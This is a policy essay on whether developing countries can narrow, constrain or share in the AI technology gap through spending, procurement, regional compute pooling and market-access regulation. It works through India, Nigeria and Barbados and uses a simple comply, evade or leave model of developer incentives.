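# Can regulation offset the AI technology gap for developing countries?

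## The technology gap and what it would mean to offset it

Artificial intelligence (AI) models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of data to produce text, images, software or predictions. A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build today's most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models. A developer is a company that trains models; far more firms use or resell models that others have trained. A developer's home state is the state with jurisdiction over its headquarters. Almost every other country is a deployer state, where people, businesses and ministries use AI models but nobody builds a frontier model.

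A deployer state controls its own laws, its public purchasing and the terms on which foreign companies may sell to its residents, but not how a developer trains a model. For developing countries, which have the least technology of their own, the question is how far those powers can offset the gap. A UN panel warned in mid-2026 that the rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, according to the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026).

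### How unequal each layer is

AI depends on a stack of layers, some much more concentrated than others. Chips are the bottom layer. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's annual statistical survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*. Developers need compute, meaning chips and the time to run them, to train models and serve them to users. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Everyone else, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf monarchies, shares the remaining 18% or so.

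Counts of data centres, the buildings that house the chips, also show a wide gap, but they are a less reliable guide than the compute estimates because a modest server hall and a campus full of AI chips each count as one building. Stanford HAI puts the American total at 5,427. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, uses a commercial directory that lists 4,438 in the United States and about 260 in all of Africa. China is far ahead of India in AI, yet the same directory lists 369 data centres in China and the report's own table lists 296 in India.

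Private investment is even more concentrated. Investors put $344.7 billion into AI in 2025, of which $285.9 billion (83%) went to the United States, $12.4 billion to China and $5.9 billion to the United Kingdom, according to Stanford figures that Cai and Guan reproduce. These figures exclude state funding, and investment does not translate directly into models. China released 30 models that Stanford HAI counts as notable that year, compared with 50 for the United States, on less than a twentieth of the private investment. South Korea followed with five, then Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom with one each. Stanford HAI selects models for technical advance, historical importance or citations, so its list reflects leading work better than it reflects all the modelling done in places like Lagos or São Paulo.

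AI skills are spread more widely. The United States still has the most AI researchers and developers, but the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and Switzerland and Singapore have more per head. Poorer countries have a shortage of these skills, which Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, trace to schooling, to universities without computing equipment or specialist staff, and to the emigration of people who do qualify.

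Applications, the layer people use directly, are the least unequal. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 24.7% of people in the Global North (broadly, the rich countries) used generative AI in the second half of 2025, against 14.1% in the Global South. The company's figures for the second quarter of 2026, which appear in IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), were 28.8% and 16.2% of the working-age population. The difference grew from 10.6 to 12.6 percentage points in less than a year, but the ratio of northern to southern use hardly changed, going from about 1.75 to 1.78.

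A country also doesn't need to develop AI to use it heavily. The United Arab Emirates leads the ranking at 70.1%, while the United States, home to most of the leading developers, is 21st at 33.0%. Most of the obstacles to use in poorer regions predate AI. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions. About 27% of people in low-income countries are online, compared with 93% in high-income ones.

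### How a gap becomes power

A country can import a technology for decades without much harm, as most countries do with aircraft. The AI gap matters politically because it can give suppliers power over the importer in at least three ways.

Profit is one reason the gap persists. When a Kenyan bank or a Brazilian law firm subscribes to a foreign model, part of the fee pays for the developer's next model, but the customer's country gains none of the resulting know-how. Revenue is concentrated in even fewer places than the models are. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Okolo and Raji describe a cycle in which investment buys a technical lead, the lead brings influence over standards and rules, and that influence protects the lead.

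The gap also makes countries dependent on foreign suppliers. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, 45 offered access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model on servers they don't control. The supplier can reprice, alter or withdraw such a model, and a suspension of model access in June 2026 showed that this risk is real. The cloud services that AI runs on are often foreign too. Cai and Guan point to Microsoft's cloud regions in South Africa, Kenya and Indonesia and to Huawei's and Alibaba's across Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Africa. They warn of lock-in, because leaving a vendor is expensive once a health service has arranged its data and procedures around it.

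Open-weight models reduce this dependence. Anyone with enough compute can download the trained parameters of such a model and run it, and the developer cannot shut it off. But the user still needs chips and engineers. As Cai and Guan put it, "Free to download is emphatically not free to use." Most developers of these models also don't release their training data, so a government that runs one cannot fully audit it.

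The military and intelligence route is harder to document, because the states that benefit have reasons to keep quiet. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists offensive cyber capability and help towards chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among the risks of recent general-purpose models. A home state can ask a company under its own law for early access to such capabilities, while a deployer state may first encounter them when someone uses them against its networks.

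Developers and their home states hold different powers. A developer decides prices, terms of service, which languages its model handles well and what the model refuses to do. The home state decides which chips may leave the country, how it taxes the company and whether to defend it abroad. The United States revoked its main executive order on AI safety in January 2025, but its controls on chip exports lasted from one administration to the next. Owners of compute hold a third kind of power. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also finds that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, though their share is growing.

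The distinction matters for leverage, the ability to change another party's conduct because it would lose something by refusing. A country with many paying users has some leverage over a company that wants to keep them. It may have none over the company's government, which loses little if those users leave and can respond with tariffs or export controls.

### Which countries are in question

"Developing country" has no single definition. The World Bank classifies economies by income, while the United Nations groups most of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific, including some countries with fairly high incomes, such as Barbados. The UN's grouping is more useful for AI because a small island can be fairly rich and still have no technology industry or bargaining power. China belongs to the group in UN diplomacy, but it builds frontier AI models, so it is among the countries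 ahead in AI technology.

The category "AI middle power" only partly overlaps with "developing country". Earlier writers used the phrase for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues use it for a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some leverage over how companies deploy models, through its market, regional influence or rule-making. Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria are both developing countries and middle powers. Canada is a rich middle power, but a borderline case because the Canadian firm Cohere trains general-purpose models, though with less computing power than the study's threshold for a frontier developer. Barbados is a developing country whose market is too small to make it a middle power by itself. An argument that holds for Brazil may therefore fail for Barbados, and success in Canada is weak evidence that the same approach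 would work in Kenya.

Cai and Guan attribute the differences to four asymmetries: infrastructure, capital and models, regulatory spillover, and multilateral influence. The figures above cover the first two. Regulatory spillover is the pressure to adapt to rules made elsewhere. Europe exerts it partly through the Brussels effect, in which a large market's rules spread abroad because companies find it cheapest to apply them everywhere. The effect is weaker when companies can cheaply follow a rule in one country and not in others. American influence comes through cloud services and chip controls, and Chinese influence through infrastructure and open-weight models. A poor country can end up paying for compliance before it has an industry to regulate. In multilateral settings, developing countries have the most influence in the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions on AI are not binding, and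 the least in technical standards bodies and export-control arrangements.

Cai and Guan sort countries into four types based on capability and policy orientation. Development-first states treat AI mainly as a tool for farming, health and schooling. Rule-balancing states, mostly in Southeast Asia, use non-binding regional guidance to keep their options open. Sovereignty-shaping states want their own infrastructure and a role in writing the rules. External-embedding states largely borrow templates from the EU, UNESCO or a regional body. The table gives some of the indicators Cai and Guan collected. The readiness rank comes from an index of 195 governments by the consultancy Oxford Insights.

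| Country | Type | AI readiness rank | People online | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Sovereignty-shaping | 22 | 84% | 214 |
| India | Sovereignty-shaping | 27 | 65% | 296 |
| Mexico | Sovereignty-shaping | 77 | 83% | 65 |
| Indonesia | Rule-balancing | 46 | 73% | 198 |
| Kenya | Development-first | 68 | 35% | 19 |
| Nigeria | Development-first | 70 | 41% | 28 |
| Rwanda | Development-first | 74 | 32% | 3 |
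| Uruguay | External-embedding | 55 | 92% | 10 |
| Most Caribbean states | External-embedding | 80–130 | 50–80% | no figure |

The spread in the table is more useful than the group labels, which are less precise than they look. Uruguay is in the group with supposedly weak capability but ranks above Kenya, Nigeria and Mexico on readiness. Cai and Guan place Kenya and Nigeria in a group wary of costly compliance rules, yet Schwab and colleagues find the two drafting some of the most demanding obligations on AI providers among the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Cai and Guan do allow for mixed cases. They wrote for a forum at China's World AI Conference and describe Chinese initiatives more warmly than American ones, which is a reason to treat their account of the great powers with caution, though it hardly affects the indicators in the table.

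### Three meanings of "offset"

People who want regulation to offset the gap may have quite different aims. Some want to narrow it by increasing a developing country's compute, skills, models or productive use of AI. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) sets out a modest version of this aim: developing countries must adapt AI to local languages and needs and avoid dependence on any single supplier, but they need not build giant all-purpose models. Others want to constrain those who are ahead by requiring foreign companies to protect children, report accidents or keep a service running. Still others want a share of the benefits, whether as tax revenue, payment for data, cheaper access or local jobs. The usual instrument for all three aims is a binding rule, which imposes a legal duty, rather than guidance or a declaration.

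Karsia, an invented country, has 30 million people and no frontier developer. Its parliament requires every company that offers a chatbot to keep children away from sexual content and to report serious incidents to a regulator within three days. Two foreign developers comply. The law has worked as a constraint, but it hasn't narrowed the technology gap, because Karsia has gained no chips, engineers or models. The gap may even have grown a little if the only local start-up spends its savings on age checks. Subscription fees still go abroad, so Karsia gains no larger share of the financial benefits.

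Now suppose Karsia adds a 5% levy on foreign AI subscriptions worth $100 million a year. The levy would not make any model safer, but it could give the country a share of the developers' revenue. If the developers absorb the levy, the treasury gains $5 million from them. If they raise their prices to match, Karsian customers pay it themselves, and the poorest may stop using the service.

An offset is a gain in control, protection or benefits that would not have happened without the rule and that survives retaliation. For any law, treaty or bargain, we can therefore ask what changed, whether it would have changed anyway, and whether the change lasted. The change has to show up in conduct, money or capability. Counting Karsia's laws would not measure this, because a statute that nobody follows alters none of them. If the two developers were already introducing the same child protections worldwide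 to satisfy a larger market, Karsian children are safer, but not because of Karsia's law. If the developers' home state threatens tariffs on Karsian exports and parliament repeals the law within a year, the law produced a real gain but not an offset, because the gain did not survive retaliation.

The hardest of these questions is usually whether the change would have happened anyway, because nobody can observe the same country without its law. The nearest substitutes are to check whether the company acted just after a ruling or months before it, and to compare its actions with what it did in similar countries that had no such rule.

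## Catching up: what each level of AI capability would cost

Narrowing the gap is the most direct of the three aims, and a government can attempt it without regulation, by spending on AI of its own. "Catching up" can mean five very different projects. A country could train frontier models alone, buy a share in a frontier developer that several governments fund together, or stay some months behind the frontier with open-weight models, either its own or other people's. It could also adapt existing models to its languages and needs, or concentrate on using AI well, whoever made it. The cost to each country falls steeply from the first option to the last. Independence from foreign suppliers also falls, but less evenly.

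### Frontier models, alone or with partners

Training a single leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Staying at the frontier costs far more, because a developer also pays for experiments, staff, data centres and the next model. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), which gives an unusually full costing, estimates that a frontier developer outside the United States would cost about $500 billion over four years. Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, wrote the essay just after the US government shut down Fable 5, Anthropic's leading model, in June 2026.

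Chips account for more than half of that. Leicht assumes about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, which would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts and cost $275–300 billion to buy and house. Renting compute until the new data centres open adds $25 billion. Staff cost $65 billion, because a project with no shares to offer must pay in cash what American developers pay in stock. Buying roughly half of the existing AI companies in the participating countries costs another $25 billion, energy and grid works $13 billion, and access to foreign coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) $3 billion. The remaining $80 billion is political spending on electricity subsidies, dividends and payments to host regions, which Leicht calls "a package of bribes". The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. He admits that his numbers may be well off and trusts only their order of magnitude.

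The estimate averages $125 billion a year. The table compares that with rounded 2025 figures for three developing countries, at market exchange rates.

| Country | GDP | Central government budget | $125 billion relative to GDP | $125 billion relative to the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | $4,000 billion | $580 billion | 3% | 22% |
| Nigeria | $280 billion | $36 billion | 45% | 3.5 times |
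| Kenya | $135 billion | $33 billion | 93% | 3.8 times |

Kenya would have to spend nearly everything its economy produces. India could find the money in principle, but it would need over one and a half times its defence budget for a single project. The sum is ordinary for the largest American companies. Brookings, a Washington think tank, expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, an average of more than $140 billion each. Leicht warns against reading too much into that comparison, since those companies need chips to serve billions of customers, while a new developer could do only research in its first years. His estimate already allows for this difference.

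Money doesn't guarantee success either. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada are the best-known attempts outside the two leading countries, and Leicht thinks neither has come close to the frontier. Even Elon Musk's xAI, which is American and has plenty of chips, now rents a cluster to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

Leicht therefore rules out any single country and proposes a coalition. His likely founders are the European Union, Canada and Australia, with an open invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea. No developing country is on the list. Other governments could contribute money in return for guaranteed access one level below the members', without full voting rights. If ten developing countries split 5% of the cost equally, each would owe $625 million a year. That is more than five times India's 2026–27 budget for its whole national AI programme, based on figures in Takshashila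 Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026).

Even a coalition that paid the full price would need American permission to buy Nvidia's chips. Leicht proposes threatening to withhold things that American chip supply depends on, above all the Dutch lithography machines that print advanced circuits. Rich countries control most of these. Tom Reed, summarising an interview with Leicht, reports that Leicht expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

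Leicht says readers can take the essay as a plan or as a proof that the plan would never work, and he does not expect governments to try it. Others are more enthusiastic about a joint developer. Public AI's *Airbus for AI* models its proposal on the European aircraft maker and argues that middle powers cannot compete separately because scale favours the largest firms at every stage, from data to deployment. Replying on Substack in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises Leicht's honesty about the price but worries that the essay is inadvertently "a case for doing nothing", because Leicht dismisses every cheaper option as self-deception.

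### Following some months behind

The main cheaper option is what Leicht calls a fast-follower, a company that stays a fairly steady distance behind the leaders. Chinese developers do this best. They make the strongest open-weight models available, which trail the American frontier by some months. The cost that press reports have often given for models such as DeepSeek's R1, a few million dollars, covers only the final training run. Almost any government could afford that much, but it leaves out the earlier experiments, the later stages of training, and the compute that a developer's own coding agents use.

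A country can also follow without training its own models, by downloading each new open-weight model and running it on chips it controls, so that no foreign company could switch it off. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that companies bidding to supply India's national programme have offered Nvidia's H100, an older but still capable chip, for around ₹140 an hour, or about $1.55 at 90 rupees to the dollar. At that rate, a server with eight of them costs about $110,000 a year to run continuously. Prices elsewhere are higher, and one server would not be enough for a national health service. Still, a ministry could keep a good model running for less than the cost of a small office building.

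Leicht doubts that a government should pay for its own fast-follower, a developer that copies the best models soon after they appear. If the United States restricts access to those models, the follower can no longer see what it is meant to copy, and a second-best model helps little if economic and military contests depend on having the best. If the United States doesn't restrict access, importing the better model is cheaper. Leicht would still let private companies try, since they weaken American bargaining power a little and give governments a secure model for work that doesn't need the best one.

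Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* takes the opposing view. It predicts that if competition among model developers stays intense, most of the profit from AI will go to hardware makers and to the firms that put models to work, and little to the developers. It therefore argues that middle powers should pool money and talent in a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier, to keep the race competitive. This seems a fair answer to half of Leicht's dilemma. Leicht's point stands if a country is locked out completely, but there are many cases short of that in which access continues at a higher price or under tighter conditions. In those cases a usable alternative is worth paying for even if the country rarely runs it, because it limits what the supplier can demand.

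### Does the speed of the frontier make following hopeless?

A more general argument says that followers waste their money however cheaply they follow, because the frontier moves faster than they can. It has three premises:

1. Only the best models matter, so an older or smaller one has little value.
2. The lag between leaders and followers grows.
3. Open-weight releases will keep falling behind, or stop.

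How much a country gains from using the best AI systems depends on the use. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues, 2026) uses the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. It argues that this premium and the speed of progress should decide a country's strategy. The premium is high in computer security, where a defender's model has to cope with whatever the attacker is using. It can also be high for companies that compete directly with American firms. It is lower for a service that answers farmers' questions by text message, because the service has no opponent and an older model still answers as well as it did when it was new.

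Leicht gives reasons to expect the second premise to come true. AI agents already do much of the work inside a leading lab, so the lab with the best agents improves fastest, and Anthropic has limited the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones. Secrecy also cuts off two of the usual ways followers catch up: hiring researchers from leading labs, and training weaker models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation). These are predictions, and followers have so far done better than they imply, as China's output of notable models shows.

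Measuring the lag in months can mislead in either direction. If the best model's score on a skill doubles every year, a follower six months behind has about 71% of the leader's score. If progress speeds up until the score doubles every six months, the same lag leaves the follower with 50%. Its relative position has worsened, which matters when the two compete. But its own model now improves twice as fast, and a school that wants a tutor in Swahili benefits from that regardless of the leader's progress.

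The third premise is the hardest to dismiss, because a handful of companies decide whether to release their models' parameters, and developing countries cannot make them continue. Those companies could close their models for profit or because their government told them to. A country that relied on open-weight models would then have only the ones it had already downloaded. That loss would grow with time, but it would be much smaller than suddenly losing access to a model on someone else's servers.

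If the lag widens, the argument holds for security and head-to-head competition. But it is little reason for a health ministry to stop using open-weight models, and no reason to stop adapting them.

### Adapting models, and the record of national programmes

Adapting a model means training it further, or training a modest one from scratch, on local languages, laws and records. This takes data, engineers and at most a few thousand chips for some months. The Indian company Sarvam, which has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, is an example from the upper end of that range. Its computing cost ₹2.47 billion (about $27 million) for 4,096 H100 chips over six months, according to press reports relayed by veda.ng, a personal website that tracks India's AI programme. The state covered ₹990 million of it.

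That subsidy came from the IndiaAI Mission. In March 2024 the cabinet approved ₹10,372 crore (about $1.15 billion) for the mission over five years. By 9 February 2026, almost two years in, the agency in charge had received ₹401 crore ($45 million), or 3.9% of the total, according to a reply to parliament reproduced by veda.ng. The government has also cut the mission's 2025–26 budget from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore, according to the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy school. Takshashila also reports that over 85% of some ₹1,100 crore in compute subsidies went to building Indian generative models. The ₹1,100 crore is nearly three times what the agency had received, so it probably counts awards, not payments.

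The chip numbers need similar care. The Government of India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support* counts more than 38,000 GPUs "onboarded" (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI work). The mission mostly signs up private cloud companies and subsidises the customers who rent from them, rather than buying chips itself, so a chip can count as onboarded before it is installed. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* gives an older and lower figure for installed chips, just over 17,300 in June 2025. According to later numbers from the Economic Times, again by way of veda.ng, providers had committed 33,099 chips, the mission had assigned 12,638 of them to projects, and users were running 7,418, or 22% of those committed.

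Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) also found that about a fifth of the GPUs were in use, and attributed this to slow installation, slow allocation and customers' lack of money. The last is plausible because users reportedly pay around 60% of the cost. In October 2026 a senior official told Business Standard, "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." The government plans to let providers sell spare capacity to customers anywhere in the world. For the next 10,000 chips, it will buy five years of running time in advance. This reassures providers but leaves taxpayers paying for any idle chips.

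The mission's funding has produced AI models. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports the government's August account to parliament, including Sarvam's releases, a speech model from Gnani.AI, multilingual models from BharatGen and a video generator from Avataar AI. It is hard to tell how much of this would have happened without the state. Sarvam's subsidy was worth about $11 million, while Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* describes a $300 million funding round that values the company at $1.5 billion. The state's support came first and may have helped attract investors, but private money on that scale could probably have paid for the chips.

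In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) thinks the government is subsidising compute when it should be subsidising data. More than 40% of the mission's allocation goes to compute, but the compute needed for any given level of ability gets cheaper every year without India's help, while nobody else will collect good data in India's 22 scheduled languages and hundreds of others. This argument is convincing for adapting existing models, and the idle chips support it. It would be a poor guide for a country trying to reach the frontier, where the compute a developer needs keeps growing even as each unit gets cheaper.

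Latin America's main regional effort is much smaller. Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, launched Latam-GPT in February 2026 with partners from across the region. The team took an open model from the American company Meta and trained it further on Latin American material, for a reported budget of about $550,000. The resulting model reflects the region better than Meta's original does. The project began with no chips of its own and ran the first version on Amazon's cloud, so the region remained just as dependent on foreign hardware.

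One of the larger commitments in Africa comes from a private company, Cassava Technologies. In March 2025 it announced that it would bring 3,000 Nvidia chips to South Africa and later 12,000 more to Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. These are announced numbers, so the comparable figure for India is 38,000, not 7,418.

### Sharing chips across a region

India's idle chips are also a reason for countries to share computing power. A small country's universities and start-ups might need a thousand chips in March and forty in April, and a national cluster big enough for March would sit mostly idle for the rest of the year. Several governments can avoid this by paying for one regional cluster and dividing up its running time. European governments already buy supercomputers this way through a joint body, EuroHPC.

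A pool of 3,000 H100 chips would cost about $40 million a year at India's tender price. Ten governments splitting it equally would each pay $4 million a year, which even quite poor states could afford or borrow. The pool would supply about 26 million chip-hours a year, enough for one and a half projects the size of Sarvam's. The chips would need to stay busy to justify the cost. Each hour used costs $1.55 at full use but about $7 at India's utilization rate of 22%, and renting from a commercial cloud would then probably be cheaper.

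*From Divide to Delivery*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, recommends that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund make AI infrastructure central to what they finance, because the upgrades often cost more than governments can raise quickly. The Center for Global Development, another Washington think tank, is more skeptical of such investments. It says they take a long time to pay off in Africa and that text messages and voice lines, which already reach poor people, get too little attention. Countries that pool computing hardware would also have to agree on who hosts it, since the host controls the electricity and its courts can order access to the data. The chips would still come from Nvidia under American export rules, so a pool would protect its members if a company withdrew a model, but not if a government cut off hardware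 sales.

### The case for adoption over subsidy

*Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Grigorian 2026, Center for Global Development) notes that much of the developing world already carries heavy public debt, so governments have little room for an AI industrial policy. They also often measure the full cost of such policies badly. Adopting AI is within reach, because it depends mainly on better governance and on conditions in which businesses can use AI productively. A government should therefore put its scarce money and attention into governance and business conditions before it subsidises chips or models.

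Leicht and Ball (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Race Worth Winning*, arguing that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in fitting frontier AI into their governments and economies. Grigorian's reason is that poor countries can't afford the alternative. Leicht and Ball are writing about countries that could afford much more, but they think the money would do more good elsewhere. Leicht has also argued for importing American AI in a separate essay, which is consistent with a proposal he co-wrote for the United States to promote AI exports to its allies.

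There is decent evidence that countries without AI developers can become heavy users. Middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam, produced more than 40% of ChatGPT's worldwide traffic in mid-2025 (World Bank, 2025). The evidence that using AI makes a country richer is weaker. Tax collection is one promising application. The rating agency Moody's, drawing on IMF data, estimates that digital systems using AI could add revenue worth up to 1.3% of GDP in countries with weak tax enforcement (Fortune, 2026). For Kenya, that would be up to about $1.75 billion a year, far more than the entire IndiaAI Mission costs. Moody's warns that governments will face costs well before they see any gains.

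Often the obstacle is something AI doesn't supply. Advice programmes have regularly improved farmers' knowledge without reliably raising yields or profits, because the farmers couldn't borrow to buy fertiliser or had nowhere to sell a surplus, and a better chatbot wouldn't change that.

The other objection is that heavier use of a foreign model deepens the lock-in that Cai and Guan warn about. The World Bank accepts this, saying that importing AI tools is not enough, and recommends national systems that work with several providers. Governments can require this in their contracts. According to the Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services*, public purchasing in low- and middle-income countries averages 13% of GDP, about $5.4 trillion a year, though AI is still a small part of it. A tender can require tests in local languages,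 data in a format that a competitor can read, and a fixed notice period before the service ends. These terms don't require new laws or chips, but they do require officials who can tell a good product from a bad one. The same source describes a long history of failed deployments and costly lock-in.

### Data centres in exchange for access

Some countries might secure their supply of AI through a compute-for-access deal, in which a government offers land, power and quick permits for a large data centre and the developer promises continued access to its best models. Reed's summary presents this as part of Leicht's preferred strategy, a division of labour in which the United States builds the models and its partners contribute data centres, components and advanced manufacturing. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht said that companies would like to spread their political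 and military risk beyond one country and escape American opposition to data centres, but can only do so where building is fast. He gives 18 to 24 months as a realistic benchmark for a big site.

A financial model of data centres by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the time it takes to get a site running affects returns more than energy prices or tax breaks do. Carnegie estimates that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. Chile or Malaysia could plausibly compete on speed. Countries with unreliable grids mostly can't, and a tax holiday would give up revenue without fixing the grid.

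Even a country that gets its data centre has only the company's promise of access. Winter-Levy and his co-authors recount that in 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic extended access to its Mythos model to institutions in fifteen partner countries, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign users, though the government later relented. They still recommend that countries find a position in the supply chain that would make the US government hesitate to cut them off. A single data centre provides little such protection. A 100-megawatt site would supply about 2% of the 5 to 6 gigawatts that Leicht thinks one frontier project needs, so a developer could do without the site more easily than the host country could do without the model.

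## Market access as a source of regulatory power

Most proposals for how a deployer state could regulate foreign AI rely on its control over who may sell to its residents. If a developer wants those customers, the government can attach conditions to the sale, and the Brussels effect may spread those conditions to other countries.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect and set out the theory in a 2020 book. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) separate two forms of it. In the de facto form, companies change what they sell outside the EU. In the de jure form, other governments adopt similar laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, had both effects. *EU AI Act*, an article by Greenleaf, adds that some EU laws apply directly to companies abroad, which makes compliance a legal duty rather than imitation. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic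 Power* (2025) objects that a theory about how rules spread has turned into a claim that Europe ought to set them. If a company follows an EU rule in Lagos, that shows only that complying was cheaper than not complying, so it is not evidence for that claim.

### Five conditions, tested on India, Nigeria and Barbados

According to Bradford, a jurisdiction can set rules for the world if five conditions all hold. It must have a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and the will to make them stricter than other jurisdictions' rules. The rules must also apply to something that cannot move to escape them, and companies must find it impractical to follow them in one place only (non-divisibility).

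India comes closest to the EU in market size. About 950 million Indians are online, twice the EU's population, but they have far less to spend, and India's economy is about a fifth the size of the EU's. Nigeria has about 95 million people online and an economy worth 1.4% of the EU's. Barbados has some 280,000 residents and an economy worth less than 0.04% of the EU's, so a developer could lose every customer there with little effect on its finances.

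The second condition, regulatory capacity, is hard for small countries to meet because a smaller market doesn't reduce the work. Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities takes the same specialists whether it has 200,000 local users or 200 million. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, had 145 staff in mid-2026, including 72 in its compliance and safety teams (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). India could hire 72 people for this work. Nigeria would struggle to match the salaries, and in Barbados 72 people would be one in every 4,000 residents. Simpler rules take far fewer people to enforce, since one official with a phone can check whether a chatbot tells users that it is a machine.

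Any country, even one as small as Barbados, can pass strict rules. India has mostly chosen not to. Schwab and colleagues find that it publishes methods for evaluating models but leaves others to apply them and places no binding duty on providers. Nigeria has a bill that would require model evaluation, risk assessment and incident reporting, but has not enacted it. When a product is the same everywhere, however, only the strictest enforced rule changes what its provider does. If the EU already requires a safety test, a Nigerian or Barbadian law requiring the same test adds a second legal duty without changing the provider's conduct.

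All three countries meet the fourth condition when they regulate services to consumers, because consumers rarely move abroad to use a different chatbot. They would not meet it if they regulated data centres or start-ups, because investors can build those in another country. Even when consumers stay, a government has less power than the theory suggests, because the supplier can leave. Residents can also download an open-weight model from a developer that has never sold anything in the country, which leaves the government no sale to put conditions on.

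Non-divisibility, where a developer can't practically change a product for one market alone, depends more on the rule than on the country. A developer can add a Hausa notice only in Nigeria, but training and maintaining a separate Nigerian model would be expensive. Non-divisibility helps the EU because the developer would rather change the product for everyone than lose Europe, but if Barbados imposed the same rule, the developer would probably leave rather than change a global product for such a small market.

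### Comply, evade or leave

In a simple model, a developer can comply with a country's rule, evade it, or leave the country. Let M be the developer's yearly profit in the country minus what the same chips would earn elsewhere, so M shrinks when chips are scarce. Let C be the yearly cost of complying, p the chance that the government catches a violation, and F the fine. The developer gains M − C by complying, M − pF on average by evading, and 0 by leaving, so it complies only if C is smaller than both M and pF.

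In a hypothetical market, a developer earns $40 million and a labelling rule costs $2 million to follow. Complying leaves the developer with $38 million, so it has no reason to leave. But it obeys only if the expected fine, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the fine, exceeds $2 million. The fine must therefore be more than $20 million if the chance of detection is 10%, but only more than $4 million if the chance is 50%. A country that would have trouble collecting a large fine can get the same result by checking more often.

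Now suppose the rule requires a change to the model itself, at a cost of $300 million. Complying would turn the developer's $40 million profit in this market into a $260 million loss, so no fine can make it comply. It evades the rule if the expected fine, pF, is below $40 million and leaves the market if pF is higher.

The result changes if ten such markets adopt the same rule. Together they are worth $400 million, while C stays at $300 million because the developer changes the model only once. Complying now earns $100 million, which is better than leaving. If the penalty for evasion is exclusion from all ten markets, evading earns $400 million × (1 − p) on average. Complying earns more than evading only when p exceeds 75%. Few regulators could be that sure of catching a hidden flaw in someone else's model, and all ten governments would also have to be willing to exclude a popular service.

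When exclusion is the penalty, the fine F equals M, so the required chance of detection is C divided by M. The table applies this to four real economies. The profit figures are invented, based on the assumption that the developer makes a profit of $5 billion a year in the EU and that its profits elsewhere are proportional to GDP.

| Market | Yearly profit (M) | Detection needed for a $2 million labelling rule | Detection needed for a $300 million model change |
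|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $5 billion | 0.04% | 6% |
| India | $1 billion | 0.2% | 30% |
| Nigeria | $70 million | 2.9% | Developer never complies |
| Barbados | $1.9 million | Developer never complies | Developer never complies |

On these assumptions, Barbados cannot get the developer to add even a label. But most of the $2 million goes to designing and testing the label. If the developer has already done that for a larger market, switching the label on in Barbados might cost $20,000, and a 1% chance of detection would be enough to make the developer comply. A small country therefore does best with rules that developers have already paid to meet in larger markets.

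A country can't overcome the limits of a small market by writing a larger fine into its law. A company with no office or bank account in Barbados can refuse to pay and lose only the Barbadian market, so the largest fine it has reason to pay is seldom much more than that market is worth to it. The limit is higher when the company has other business in the country. Google, which sells advertising almost everywhere, has more to lose than a developer that sells only AI subscriptions.

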